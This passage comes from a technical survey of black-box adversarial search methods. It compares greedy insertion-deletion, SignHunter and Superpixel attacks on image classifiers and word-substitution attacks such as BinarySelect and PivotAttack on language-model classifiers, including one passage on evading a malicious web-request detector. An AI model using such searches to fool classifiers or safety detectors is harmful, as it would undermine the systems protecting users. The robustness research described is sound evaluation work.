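Raising the second pixel alone would increase the loss from 0.127 to 0.693, a gain of 0.57, the same as for the first pixel by symmetry. Raising it after the first increases the loss from 0.693 to 2.127, a gain of 1.43. Because the gain grew as the set of changes grew, the loss is not submodular.

The result depends on the score, though. If the searcher tries to lower the probability of the correct class instead of its logarithm, the first pixel lowers it by 0.38 and the second by another 0.38. The gains are equal, so this example no longer violates the condition. The logarithm caused the violation because it stretches differences between small probabilities.

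Using the probability does not solve the problem in general. If both pixels start at −1 instead of 0, the model is surer of the correct class. Changing the first pixel then lowers the probability from 0.982 to 0.881, a gain of 0.10, and changing the second lowers it to 0.500, a gain of 0.38. The margin in logarithms has equal gains from either starting point, because in this model it is $-(x_1+x_2)$. In a deep network, none of the three scores is exactly linear in the pixels, so none is sure to have diminishing returns.

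Using the loss or the probability as the score affects lazy greedy, which compares gains measured at different times, but not a searcher who re-tests every candidate, because both scores rank the candidates in the same order. With the loss, the second pixel in the example would still be listed with a gain of 0.57 after its true gain had risen to 1.43. An element whose stored gain is too low can be re-tested after worse ones, and if its stored gain is negative, the pass may end without testing it again. The searcher here could switch scores without extra queries, because the probability is $e^{-f}$.

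Moon and colleagues argue that greedy methods still work well if a score is close to submodular, and they tested this on 100 CIFAR-10 images. Greedy insertion alone generally reached about the same loss as white-box PGD, and local search with removals reached a slightly higher loss. This is better evidence for the method than any theorem that assumes submodularity, but it comes from a single network.

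### Large blocks before small ones

Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike, and the slopes of the score at neighbouring pixels often share a sign. Moon and colleagues therefore start with square blocks and treat each block in each colour channel as one element. For ImageNet, they use a 256 × 256 pixel perturbation and enlarge it to 299 × 299, the input size of Inception-v3. The first blocks are 32 pixels wide, which gives 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 elements instead of 196,608. For CIFAR-10, the first blocks are 4 pixels wide, which also gives 192 elements.

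After a round of insertion and deletion, the searcher splits each block into four. The smaller blocks keep the sign of the block they came from, so the next round starts from the current picture and only has to correct the parts where that sign was wrong. A large block may contain pixels with slopes of both signs, which partly cancel, so its gain can be close to zero even though its pixels matter. Splitting the block lets its parts take different signs. Each split quadruples the number of elements, from 192 to 768 to 3,072, so a searcher limited to few queries relies mostly on the large blocks.

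Even 192 queries is a lot to use before making any change, so Moon and colleagues divide the blocks into batches of 64 and run insertion and then deletion on one batch before measuring the next. The best block in a batch may not be the best in the picture, but the score starts to rise after 64 queries.

The searcher has to choose only the starting block size, and the method does not seem very sensitive to it. The success rate on ImageNet changed little whether the search started from blocks of 32, 64 or 128 pixels. The results of Bandits, the gradient-estimation method that reuses earlier queries, varied more when Moon and colleagues changed its settings.

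### The one-third guarantee

Feige, Mirrokni and Vondrák (2009), in *Maximizing non-monotone submodular functions*, proved that local search with additions and removals cannot do arbitrarily badly on a submodular score. ("Non-monotone" means that adding an element may lower the score, as it can here.) Let $A$ be a local optimum, $\bar{A}$ the set of all elements outside it and $C$ the best possible set. If the score is submodular and never negative, then

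$$2F(A) + F(\bar{A}) \ge F(C).$$

At least one of $A$ and $\bar{A}$ must therefore score at least a third of the maximum, and the searcher returns the better one.

The proof is short. Starting from the local optimum $A$, remove elements one at a time until only those also in $C$ remain. Removing any one of them from $A$ itself does not help, and diminishing returns make the remaining elements worth at least as much in the smaller sets, so the later removals do not help either. Hence $F(A \cap C) \le F(A)$. The same argument with additions gives $F(A \cup C) \le F(A)$. The other ingredient is an equivalent definition of submodularity: for any two sets, the scores of their union and their intersection add up to no more than the scores of the sets themselves. Applying this twice gives

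$$F(A \cup C) + F(\bar{A}) \ge F(C \setminus A) + F(V), \qquad F(A \cap C) + F(C \setminus A) \ge F(C) + F(\emptyset),$$

where $V$ is the set of all elements. Adding the two lines cancels $F(C \setminus A)$. Since $F(V)$ and $F(\emptyset)$ are not negative, leaving them out keeps the inequality true, and replacing $F(A \cup C)$ and $F(A \cap C)$ by $F(A)$ gives the result.

Local search can perform this badly. Feige and colleagues give an example with four points, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and four arrows, from $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$, $c$ to $b$ and $c$ to $d$. The score of a set is the number of arrows that leave it. The set $\{a, c\}$ scores 3, which is the maximum. The set $\{a, b\}$ scores 1, and so does every set that differs from it by one point, so a search that arrives there stops. Its complement $\{c, d\}$ also scores 1.

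The one-third guarantee is not much better than chance, since Feige and colleagues show that a set chosen by tossing a coin for each element scores at least a quarter of the maximum on average, under the same assumptions. They also show that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above a half would take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of elements. Dobzinski and Mor (2015) recount in *A Deterministic Algorithm for Maximizing Submodular Functions* that Niv Buchbinder and colleagues reached one half in 2012 with a randomised algorithm. The one-third guarantee is therefore no longer the best available for submodular scores.

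Whether reaching a third of the maximum score guarantees a wrong answer also depends on the score used. With 1,000 classes, a cross-entropy loss above 6.9 guarantees a wrong answer, because the correct class then has a probability below 1 in 1,000 and some other class must have more. A third of the maximum is sure to exceed 6.9 only if the largest achievable loss is above 20.7. If the score is the total probability of the wrong classes, it cannot exceed 1, and even when the maximum is 1, reaching a third of it can leave the correct class with a probability of 0.67.

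In a targeted search, the score is the logarithm of the target's probability, so it is never above zero. Moon and colleagues note that adding a constant makes such a score non-negative, but this also weakens the guarantee. If the score runs from −20 to 0, adding 20 raises the maximum to 20, and the guarantee is a third of that, or 6.7. On the original scale, that is a score of −13.3, or a target probability below two in a million.

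### When the score is only nearly submodular

Moon and colleagues extend the guarantee to scores that are not quite submodular. They measure the departure with a submodularity index $\lambda$. Take any set and any two elements outside it, add up the gains from adding each element alone, and subtract the gain from adding both together. The index is the smallest value of this difference over all sets and pairs, or zero if none is negative. In the two-pixel example the separate gains are 0.57 each and the joint gain is 2.00, so $\lambda$ is about −0.87. The guarantee becomes

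$$2F(A) + F(\bar{A}) \ge F(C) + \xi\lambda,$$

where $\xi$ depends on how the local optimum and the best set overlap:

$$\xi = \binom{|A \setminus C|}{2} + \binom{|C \setminus A|}{2} + |V \setminus (A \cup C)|\,|A| + |C \setminus A|\,|A \cap C|.$$

These terms count pairs of elements, so $\xi$ grows with the square of the number of elements. If 48 of 192 blocks are in both $A$ and $C$, 48 are only in $A$, 48 are only in $C$ and 48 are in neither, then $\xi$ is 1,128 + 1,128 + 4,608 + 2,304 = 9,168. If the worst pair anywhere violates diminishing returns by just 0.001, the right-hand side falls by 9.2. That could exceed the largest loss the searcher can reach, which would make the bound useless. Nobody can measure $\lambda$ for a real network, since that would mean checking every set.

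The guarantee also assumes that the search runs until it reaches a local optimum. To save queries, Moon and colleagues instead ran only one round of insertion and deletion at each block size, although an element that did not help during insertion may help after the deletions. The guarantee therefore does not directly cover their results, even if the score is submodular. Allowing more queries would not easily fix this. Feige and colleagues limit the number of queries by accepting only changes that improve the score by a small fixed percentage, but the limit still grows slightly faster than the cube of the number of elements. For 192 blocks, the cube is about 7 million.

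### What the 2019 experiments found

Moon and colleagues ran three tests, all with the per-pixel limits given earlier. One used 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, a budget of 20,000 queries, and a network hardened by adversarial training (training on perturbed pictures). The other two used ordinary Inception-v3 and the earlier ImageNet query budgets, with 10,000 pictures for untargeted searches and 1,000 for targeted ones. The table gives the success rate and, for the black-box methods, the median number of queries.

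| Search | Hardened CIFAR-10 network | ImageNet, untargeted | ImageNet, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, white-box | 47.2% | 99.9% | 100% |
| NES | 29.5%, 900 | 80.3%, 900 | 99.7%, 12,650 |
| Bandits | 38.6%, 459 | 94.9%, 286 | 92.3%, 18,642 |
| Moon and colleagues | 48.0%, 356 | 98.5%, 237 | 99.9%, 5,373 |

Their search had the highest success rate and the lowest median of the three black-box methods in every test. The medians understate its lead where success rates differ, because a method that solves only the easier pictures can have a low median. (On the pictures that NES also solved, its lead in average queries over Bandits was wider, and its lead in success rate grew at smaller perturbation limits.)

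The comparison is fairer to the rival methods in some tests than in others. On CIFAR-10, Moon and colleagues tuned both NES and Bandits with a systematic search over their settings, and for the untargeted ImageNet test they used settings supplied by the inventors of Bandits. No settings existed for targeted searches with Bandits, so Moon and colleagues had to find their own. Bandits did worse than the older NES in those searches, but better tuning might have changed that.

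One round on the first 192 blocks starts with 192 queries for the initial measurements. If the searcher raises half the blocks, it takes at least 93 more queries to choose them and 96 to check whether any should come back down, for a total of about 380. The median for untargeted searches on ImageNet was 237 queries, so more than half of the successful ones probably ended before finishing one round. They succeeded because of the large blocks and the greedy choice among them, with little need for removals. The median for targeted searches was 5,373, which suggests that these typically went on to blocks of 8 pixels or smaller, where there was more to correct.

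### SignHunter: flipping halves, quarters and eighths

*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) searches the same corners with a simpler rule. Its method, SignHunter, starts with a sign for every number, for example all plus, and queries the matching corner. The searcher then flips every sign and queries again, keeping the flip unless the loss drops below the best so far. The searcher does the same with the first half of the numbers, then the second half, then each quarter, each eighth and so on down to single numbers. Each trial takes one query. The searcher doesn't keep a list of gains, and tests each group only once.

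With a linear score, flipping a group $G$ whose current signs are $q_i$ changes the loss by

$$-2\epsilon \sum_{i \in G} q_i\, g_i.$$

The searcher keeps the flip if the wrong signs in the group outweigh the right ones, with each number weighted by its slope.

Flipping the signs one at a time would recover every sign of a linear score's gradient in $d+1$ queries, where $d$ is the number of values in the picture. SignHunter needs more queries to finish because it also tests all the larger groups, but it can make most of its progress early. In an example that Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly give, all slopes have the same size, and the starting signs are right in the first half of the picture and wrong in the second. Flipping everything makes the first half wrong and the second half right, which leaves the loss unchanged. Flipping the first half back then makes every sign right, after three queries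 including the first one.

SignHunter is guaranteed to do at least as well as FGSM after $2^{\lceil \log_2 d + 1 \rceil}$ queries, which is between two and four times the picture's size $d$, if the loss is close enough to linear over a step of the full perturbation limit. By then the searcher has flipped each number individually, so under this condition every sign is correct. For a CIFAR-10 picture this takes 8,192 queries.

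This guarantee does not need submodularity, but near-linearity is also a strong assumption. FGSM is a modest standard as well, since PGD usually beats it. For Inception-v3, the guarantee requires over a million queries, while the experiments allowed 10,000. As with the one-third guarantee, the method succeeds in practice well before the theorem applies. On CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean limit, SignHunter failed on 21% of pictures and FGSM on 32%. SignHunter's successful attacks used an average of 692 queries.

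The searcher can stop early because an attack does not need every sign. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly gave FGSM the correct signs for only the 30% of numbers with the steepest slopes and random signs for the rest. The attack still fooled ordinary networks on about 70% of pictures.

Under a per-pixel limit of 0.05 on ImageNet, SignHunter failed on 2% of pictures, compared with 7% for Bandits and 26% for NES. Under a Euclidean limit of 5, SignHunter failed on 23% and Bandits on 11%. SignHunter has to change all 268,203 numbers in a picture by the same amount, so the Euclidean limit leaves less than 0.01 for each, while other methods can concentrate the change where it matters most.

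### Choosing carefully or moving quickly

Moon and colleagues' insertion-deletion search measures 64 blocks before changing any of them, while SignHunter can keep a change after each query. *Square Attack* compares both with its own method, which changes random squares, on Inception-v3. The median number of queries was 237 for the insertion-deletion search, 95 for SignHunter and 24 for Square Attack, and the failure rates were 1.5%, 1.0% and 0.3%. On an ordinary network, then, choosing the best block did not save enough queries to make up for those spent measuring.

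Alternating seems to help against hardened networks. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) compared the insertion-deletion search with SignHunter and Square Attack on 19 ImageNet networks, most of them hardened, with a per-pixel limit of 4 out of 255. After 100 trial changes, SignHunter was ahead of the insertion-deletion search on all 19 networks. After 1,000, the insertion-deletion search was ahead of SignHunter on 18 and Square Attack on 16. The main exception was an ordinary ResNet-50, where it reached 72.0%, compared with 80.8% for SignHunter and 84.6% for Square Attack.

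On hardened networks, the insertion-deletion search often differed from SignHunter by only two or three percentage points and from Square Attack by less than one. All these rates include pictures that the network misclassified before any attack, which raises every method's figure equally. A likely reason for the reversal is that many corners fool an ordinary network, so speed matters most, while few fool a hardened one, so the search has to get more of the signs right. Oe and colleagues did not test this explanation.

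SignHunter's groups are horizontal bands, because it divides the picture in the order in which the numbers are listed, and the other two methods use squares. Oe and colleagues tested a different shape, superpixels, which are compact patches of similar colour that follow the outlines in the picture. Their search flips these patches in random order and keeps the flips that do not lower the score. Once it has tried them all, it divides the picture into smaller patches. After 1,000 trial changes, it had the highest success rate on all 19 networks, beating the best of the older methods by an average of 2.1 percentage points.

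*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) also questions splitting the image into fixed halves, in a search with label-only access. If the true gradient signs come in blocks, a half or quarter of the image will usually cut across them, and slopes of opposite sign within the group cancel. The paper compares repeated halving with a search that begins with a pattern of signs and treats each stretch of equal signs as one group. For ImageNet images, the patterns contained about 20,000, 11,000 or 6,000 stretches, depending on the block size, while the true gradients contained more than 50,000 blocks. The search therefore has far fewer groups to test than there are true blocks, but this can save queries only if the pattern's boundaries roughly match the real ones.

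## Searching over word substitutions in text

A text search can only keep a word or replace it with another, whereas an image search can make a pixel slightly brighter. Several tools from the image searches therefore don't work on text. The searcher has no step size to shrink and no number like $\epsilon$ to separate small changes from large ones. SimBA tries the opposite change when one fails, but replacing a word has no opposite.

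Text searches instead use a list of permitted replacements for each word. Many take the list from a word embedding, which places words with related meanings close together in a space with many dimensions. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), for example, permits the ten nearest words within a fixed distance. Other searches use databases of synonyms. Most searches also apply constraints that the changed text must satisfy, such as keeping the same part of speech.

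The number of possible texts is finite but very large. If a text has $W$ words and each has $T$ permitted replacements, then every word has $T+1$ options, counting the original. All combinations except one change the text, so the number of changed texts is

$$(T+1)^W - 1,$$

as Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, calculate. For a review of 100 words with 20 replacements each, this number has 133 digits.

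Slopes can still be estimated indirectly. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) adapted ZOO to text. The method tries several neighbours of a word in the text, uses the model's scores to estimate a promising direction in the embedding space, moves that way and picks the nearest real word. Under strict constraints, it succeeded on 20.4% of movie reviews, compared with 20.6% for a plain greedy search. Often one of the sampled neighbours changed the label by itself, so the search could stop before estimating a direction.

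### Testing every replacement, or ranking the words first

Full greedy search applies the best-improvement rule to words. In each round, the searcher tests every permitted replacement of every word and keeps the best one. In the 100-word review, the first round takes 100 × 20 = 2,000 queries. The second takes 1,980 because the searcher normally replaces each word only once. Replacing ten words takes 19,100 queries in total. Longer texts need more queries per round and may need more rounds, so the total can grow as $W^2T$.

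Ranking the words first takes far fewer queries. The searcher deletes each word in turn, queries the shortened text and notes how far the probability of the correct class falls. This takes 100 queries and ranks the words by importance. The searcher then tries the 20 replacements for the most important word, keeps the best one and moves on to the next word. Replacing ten words takes 100 + 10 × 20 = 300 queries, and the total grows only as $WT$.

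But the ranking is based on the original text and may be out of date after a few replacements. It also measures how much the classifier relies on a word, which is a poor guide if that word has no useful replacement. A variant called PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) addresses this by testing the replacements during the ranking, but that takes about as many queries as a full greedy round. In Yoo and colleagues' tests, PWWS used more queries than full greedy search in 8 of 15 cases, and its average success rate was slightly lower.

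### Keeping several candidates

Beam search keeps the best $b$ texts after each round instead of only one, and tests every replacement in each of them. The second-best replacement in one round may work better than the best one after other words have changed, and a beam keeps it available. With a beam of eight, the 100-word review needs 2,000 queries in the first round and up to 15,840 in the second. The total grows as $bW^2T$.

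A genetic algorithm works with a population of changed texts. In each round, the searcher keeps the best text and makes new ones by combining pairs of parents, favoring parents with better scores. Each word in a new text comes from one of its two parents. The searcher then picks a random word in the new text, tests its replacements and keeps the best. With a population of $p$, $g$ rounds and $T$ replacements per word, the number of queries grows as $gpT$, which does not depend on the length of the text. Yoo and colleagues used a population of 60 and at most 20 rounds, or up to about 24,000 queries if each word has 20 replacements.

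Particle swarm optimisation also uses a population, but it records the best earlier version of each text. In every round, it copies into each text some words from that version and some from the best version found in the whole population. It also generates all the permitted replacements for each text and makes one of them at random. The number of queries grows as $gpWT$, or up to 2.4 million for the example. Actual searches use far fewer because they stop as soon as the label changes and because real lists of replacements are often short.

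### Comparing searches with the same permitted replacements

Early papers often introduced a new search method and new constraints together, so nobody could tell which had raised the success rate. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) reported that its ranking search, TextFooler, had a higher success rate than an earlier genetic algorithm. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) ran both with TextFooler's constraints, and the genetic algorithm succeeded more often, at 95.0% against 91.1%. TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from its looser constraints. But TextFooler used far fewer queries, averaging 77 against the genetic algorithm's 3,226.

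Yoo and colleagues extended this kind of comparison to all the searches above. They attacked BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time. They used 1,000 Yelp reviews, 500 single-sentence movie reviews, and 1,000 texts from SNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another.

They also fixed three search spaces, each a combination of permitted replacements and constraints. The first took replacements from a version of the GloVe word embedding adjusted to bring synonyms together and push opposites apart. It required a similarity of at least 0.9 between the original and replacement words, and between the original and changed texts. The second took replacements from HowNet, a knowledge base that describes words by basic units of meaning, and the third from WordNet, a database of English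 words and their synonyms. These two required a minimum similarity between the texts but not between the words. All three required each replacement to be the same part of speech as the original word.

The table shows the success rates for BERT on Yelp, followed by the average number of queries in successful searches.

| Search | Word embedding | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order of words | 29.9%, 61 | 53.9%, 118 | 72.3%, 279 |
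| Ranking by deletion | 33.7%, 189 | 54.3%, 238 | 91.9%, 364 |
| Full greedy | 39.5%, 810 | 63.2%, 1,480 | 93.2%, 3,668 |
| Beam of eight | 42.7%, 5,546 | 67.3%, 9,674 | 95.6%, 19,810 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6%, 5,098 | 62.1%, 8,257 | 89.3%, 11,015 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2%, 20,279 | 74.9%, 28,971 | 96.6%, 62,346 |

With the word embedding, switching from ranking to particle swarm raised the success rate by 13.5 percentage points but multiplied the queries by more than 100. With full greedy search, switching from the word embedding to HowNet raised the success rate by 53.7 points. The permitted replacements therefore mattered far more here than the search method. Ranking by deletion with HowNet used 364 queries and succeeded almost twice as often as the word-embedding search that used the most queries.

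The search method mattered more on the movie reviews. Against BERT with HowNet replacements, ranking by deletion succeeded on 53.6% of them and a beam of eight on 81.2%. Most of that gap came from retesting all the words after each replacement, since full greedy search already reached 78.6%, with 214 queries to the beam's 632. (Yoo and colleagues suggest that replacements may have roughly diminishing returns on models like BERT, which would help to explain why greedy search comes so close.)

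Searches that used more queries did not always succeed more often. Over all 15 combinations of model, dataset and search space, particle swarm beat the beam of eight by only 1.2 points on average. The genetic algorithm used more queries than the beam in 11 combinations and had a higher success rate in one. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranking for long texts or when queries are limited, and beam search for short texts. However, ranking changes more words. On Yelp texts where every method succeeded with the word embedding, it replaced 6.9% of the words on average, compared with 3.4% for full greedy search and 3.2% for the beam.

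On SNLI's short sentences with the same word embedding, full greedy search took 7 queries against 22 for ranking, and was slightly more successful. The formulas favour ranking because they assume that $T$ is large, but Berger and colleagues found that the average word in this embedding has only 0.72 neighbours with a similarity of 0.9 or more. A full round on 100 words would therefore take about 72 queries, while ranking them takes 100 before the searcher has replaced anything. The other constraints reduce the number of possible replacements further.

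The same count shows that some sentences have few possible versions to search. Words with any permitted neighbour have 2.63 on average, so only about 27% of words can have one. A 20-word sentence would then have five or six replaceable words and around a thousand possible versions, few enough to query them all. This figure is rough, because Berger and colleagues averaged over the vocabulary, and words in actual sentences may differ. For such a sentence, a searcher with a thousand queries could establish that no permitted set of replacements fools the classifier, which no search on a picture can do.

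Berger and colleagues also tried choosing words and replacements at random and keeping any that improved the score. With one pass through the sentence, this succeeded on 10.1% of SNLI examples, about half the success rate of greedy search, and used 2.6 queries. Repeated passes raised the success rate to 18.7%. Without any constraints, repeated random choice succeeded on 99.9% of examples with 7.3 queries, compared with 100% and 422 queries for greedy search. However, random choice replaced 16.3% of the words, while greedy search replaced 5.9%.

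They concluded that the standard tests were poor at telling search methods apart, because strict constraints left almost nothing to choose from and without constraints nearly everything worked. The results on Yelp fit this explanation. The gap between ranking and particle swarm was 13.5 points in the strictest space, 20.6 in the intermediate one, which used WordNet, and 4.7 in the loosest.

### Finding important words with fewer queries

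Ranking by deletion uses one query per word before the first replacement, which is a large share of the total on a long review. Ghosh and Rusert (2024), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, reduced this with a halving search. The searcher removes the first half of the text and queries what is left, then does the same with the second half. Whichever removal lowers the probability of the correct class more points to the half worth exploring, and the searcher splits that half again until one word remains. Each split takes two queries, so a text of $n$ words needs about

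$$2\log_2 n$$

queries, or 16 for 256 words. The searcher stores every result and uses it to choose where to look for the next word.

On 1,000 IMDB film reviews, which are much longer than the single-sentence ones, BinarySelect took an average of 17.2 queries to find its first word and 57.0 to find its first ten, compared with 230.6 for deleting every word in turn. On short news items from the AG News dataset, finding ten words took 35.9 queries, only slightly fewer than the 39.5 for deleting every word.

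BinarySelect can miss important words because opposing effects within a group of words can cancel, as they can within a large block of pixels. Suppose removing one word from the first half of a review lowers the probability by 0.30, while removing the rest of that half raises it by 0.25. If the effects add up, removing the whole half lowers the probability by only 0.05. If the second half has ten words worth 0.02 each, removing it lowers the probability by 0.20, so BinarySelect searches the second half and passes over the strongest word in the text. In 583 of the 1,000 IMDB reviews, the first ten words that BinarySelect found did not include the top word in the full ranking. Ten randomly chosen words missed it in 921 reviews.

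These misses reduce the success rate. With WordNet replacements and at most 15 words changed, ranking by deletion lowered BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 97.9% to 54.4% with 317 queries, while BinarySelect lowered it to 70.0% with 173. BinarySelect's trade-off between queries and accuracy was better on Yelp, where ranking by deletion lowered accuracy to 47.2% with 222 queries and BinarySelect lowered it to 52.6% with 150.

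With no cap on the number of words, BinarySelect became the less query-efficient method. Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, it used 526 queries per IMDB review, compared with 407 for full ranking, and both methods left the model with nearly the same accuracy. A search that explores the whole text has to query every word and every larger piece. For 256 words, that takes 510 queries, about twice as many as deleting each word once.

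Ghosh and Rusert calculated that a searcher who knew in advance how many words had to be replaced in each review would need only 341 queries on average, using BinarySelect for 30 words or fewer and full ranking otherwise. They tried to predict the number of words from the classifier's initial confidence, but the best version took 419 queries, more than full ranking alone.

*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) combines the two methods within each text. In Hybrid Select, the searcher splits the text into $N$ pieces and follows the most important one, but switches to deleting single words once a piece is shorter than 10% of the text. With 200 words and $N=3$, the pieces have about 67, 22 and then 7 words, and the searcher switches at 7. If the search has to cover the whole text, this takes 3 + 9 + 27 queries for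 the pieces and 200 for the words, or 239 in all, compared with 398 for BinarySelect. A sentence-level version makes the first split at sentence boundaries to avoid cutting sentences in half.

Dynamic Select sets $N$ according to the length of the text. The searcher first tries several values on separate texts from the same dataset and notes which value used the fewest queries in each of five length ranges. The results below exclude the queries used in these trials.

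The table gives the average number of queries in successful searches on IMDB, with no cap on the number of words changed. The Hybrid column reports results for the sentence-level version with $N=3$.

| Target model | Full ranking | BinarySelect | Hybrid | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 425 | 484 | 362 | 456 |
| DeBERTa | 303 | 372 | 302 | 384 |
| GPT-2 | 593 | 652 | 443 | 552 |
| GPT-Neo | 462 | 583 | 445 | 553 |
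| T5 | 412 | 480 | 368 | 429 |
| Llama 3 | 430 | 547 | 454 | 497 |

Belde and colleagues report that Hybrid Select used about 25% fewer queries than BinarySelect on DistilBERT (362 instead of 484). Compared with full ranking, it used 15% fewer on the same model and about 8% fewer on average across the six models. On Llama 3, the newest of them, this version used more queries than full ranking. Other versions did better on particular models, but a searcher would not know beforehand which one to use. Success rates stayed within a point or two of full ranking except on GPT-2, where the rate rose from 90% to 98%.

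Dynamic Select used more queries than full ranking on every model except GPT-2. Combining it with Hybrid Select reduced the number of queries to 395 on DistilBERT, but the combination's success rate fell to 69% on GPT-2 and 73% on GPT-Neo.

All these methods still look for one important word at a time, although meaning often depends on combinations of words. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "It's hard to resist his enthusiasm", whose positive meaning depends on "hard" and "resist" as a pair. Using only the model's output labels, the attack greedily builds a small set of words that keeps the label the same while other words are masked at random, then replaces the words in that set. With 100 queries per text, it succeeded against BERT on 47.5% of single-sentence movie reviews, compared with 41.3% for the best older method. Against Qwen2.5, a more recent language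 model trained here as a classifier, it succeeded on 32.1%, compared with 30.0%.

Finding the right set of words explains only part of this. When Liang and colleagues used a random set against an LSTM, the success rate on the same kind of reviews fell from 50.6% to 46.0%. In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) found that different label-only searches succeed on partly different texts, and that running three of them in sequence within one query budget beat the best single method.

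### Whether a success is a real error

A search that changes the meaning of a text may also change its correct label. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, the description of a film changed from "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's output switched from positive to negative, but many readers would also call the new description negative.

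*Is BERT Really Robust?* checked whether word substitutions preserved meaning by asking people if the original and changed sentences were similar, ambiguous or dissimilar. Morris and colleagues object that people may call two sentences similar just because only a few words differ. They instead asked people how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed 4 as the minimum. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm's averaged 2.70.

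They then tightened TextFooler's constraints until people generally agreed that the meaning was the same. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 between words and 0.98 between sentences, and added a grammar checker. Average ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, but the success rate on Yelp fell from 93.2% to 5.3%, and it fell by at least 71 percentage points on each of the five datasets. The word similarity threshold had the largest effect, and removing it alone brought the rate on Yelp back up to 74.6%.

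The share of reviews on which TextFooler finds a real error probably lies between the two figures. A replacement can change a review's meaning while leaving it clearly positive, and a classifier that then labels it negative has made a real mistake. A fixed similarity limit also rejects some good synonyms as well as bad ones.

The high success rates with HowNet are open to the same doubt. Yoo and colleagues dropped the similarity threshold for single words there because they assumed that replacements from a curated knowledge base would be close in meaning. Their threshold for whole texts was 0.9, lower than the 0.98 that Morris and colleagues had settled on, though the two papers measured sentence similarity differently.

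Similarity scores are even less reliable when small details matter. *WADBERT* (2026) tested word replacements on a system that detects malicious web requests. One method's changed requests averaged similarity scores of 0.92 and 0.97 on two datasets, but the paper notes that such scores do not guarantee that a request is still valid or malicious. The detector is right to let through a request that has become harmless.

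A more direct test is to have people label the texts. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) compares how accurately people classify changed texts and originals. People also misjudge some originals, so only a difference in accuracy between the two groups suggests that the replacements altered the correct answer.

Belde and colleagues did not have people check their replacements, so it is unclear how many of the successes their query counts are based on are real errors. On IMDB their searches changed roughly a tenth of the words, but on AG News they usually changed more than a quarter, which makes it much harder to assume that the original label still applies.

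## How many queries are needed

Published query counts for a single picture range from about one to more than 100,000. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the searcher can see and already knows, but some comes from how researchers count queries.

### Reading a query count

Papers often report the average number of queries over the searches that succeeded. A few difficult pictures can dominate this average, so Guo and colleagues consider the median more representative. In their targeted tests, the low-frequency version of SimBA had a lower median than the single-pixel version (4,854 queries against 7,038) but a higher mean (8,824 against 7,899). It needed fewer queries on a typical picture but more on the hard ones, and on about 2.5% of pictures it had found no adversarial input after 60,000 queries.

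The average also depends on which pictures a search manages to solve. Suppose search A solves 80 of 100 pictures with 500 queries each. Search B solves the same 80 with 400 queries each, and another 15 with 8,000 each. B is better on every picture, but its average is

$$\frac{80 \times 400 + 15 \times 8{,}000}{95} = 1{,}600,$$

more than three times A's. If both searches have to stop at 5,000 queries, B no longer solves the 15 hard pictures and its average drops to 400. Lowering the cap has made the same search look four times cheaper.

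B's median is 400 with either cap, so the median avoids the problem here. Another option is to count each failure as using the full cap. With a cap of 10,000, A then averages 2,400 queries and B averages 2,020, which ranks them correctly. But most of A's average comes from the cap, and doubling the cap would raise it to 4,400 without changing the search.

To deal with this, Moon and colleagues (2019) also averaged query counts over only the pictures that NES, the weakest method in their comparison, had solved. On the hardened CIFAR-10 network, their search averaged 1,261 queries over all its successes, about a third fewer than the 1,877 Bandits averaged over its own. On the pictures NES had solved, their search averaged 247 queries, less than half of Bandits' 520.

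The pictures that NES could not solve account for the difference. NES succeeded on 29.5% of pictures and Moon and colleagues' search on 48.0%. If their search solved everything NES did, it must have averaged about 2,900 queries on the others, nearly 12 times as many as on the pictures both methods solved. The average of 247 is therefore fair for comparing the methods but a poor guide to how many queries a hard picture needs. A curve of success rate against number of queries serves both purposes, because readers can compare the methods at any query budget.

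### Searching with labels alone

A searcher with label-only access often starts with an image that the model already misclassifies, such as a heavily distorted copy of the original, and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. A binary search along the line between the two images finds the boundary where the label changes, and ten queries locate it to within about a thousandth of the line's length. The searcher then uses most of the queries to find a point on the boundary that is closer to the original. One common method makes many small random changes to an image near the boundary and uses the resulting labels to estimate which way the boundary faces.

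Guo and colleagues compared SimBA with three label-only methods from 2017 and 2018. On ImageNet, these averaged 30,000, 71,100 and 123,407 queries, between 18 and 74 times as many as single-pixel SimBA. Their perturbations were also larger, with average Euclidean distances of 5.98 to 6.98, compared with 3.98 for SimBA. All three had a 100% success rate because a label-only search of this kind starts with a misclassified picture and keeps it misclassified throughout. Its query count therefore depends on how close to the original the researchers wanted the picture to get before stopping.

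Later papers often fix the query budget instead. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) measured how many CIFAR-10 pictures each method could turn into adversarial inputs within a fixed distance of the original. The paper's method, SQBA, uses directions from a surrogate model until they stop helping, then estimates directions from the target's labels. Two older methods, HopSkipJump and Sign-Opt, use only the labels. The table gives success rates against a ResNet-18.

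| Method | 100 queries | 250 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1.2% | 9.7% | 33.2% | 60.5% |
| Sign-Opt | 8.5% | 10.5% | 11.4% | 32.1% |
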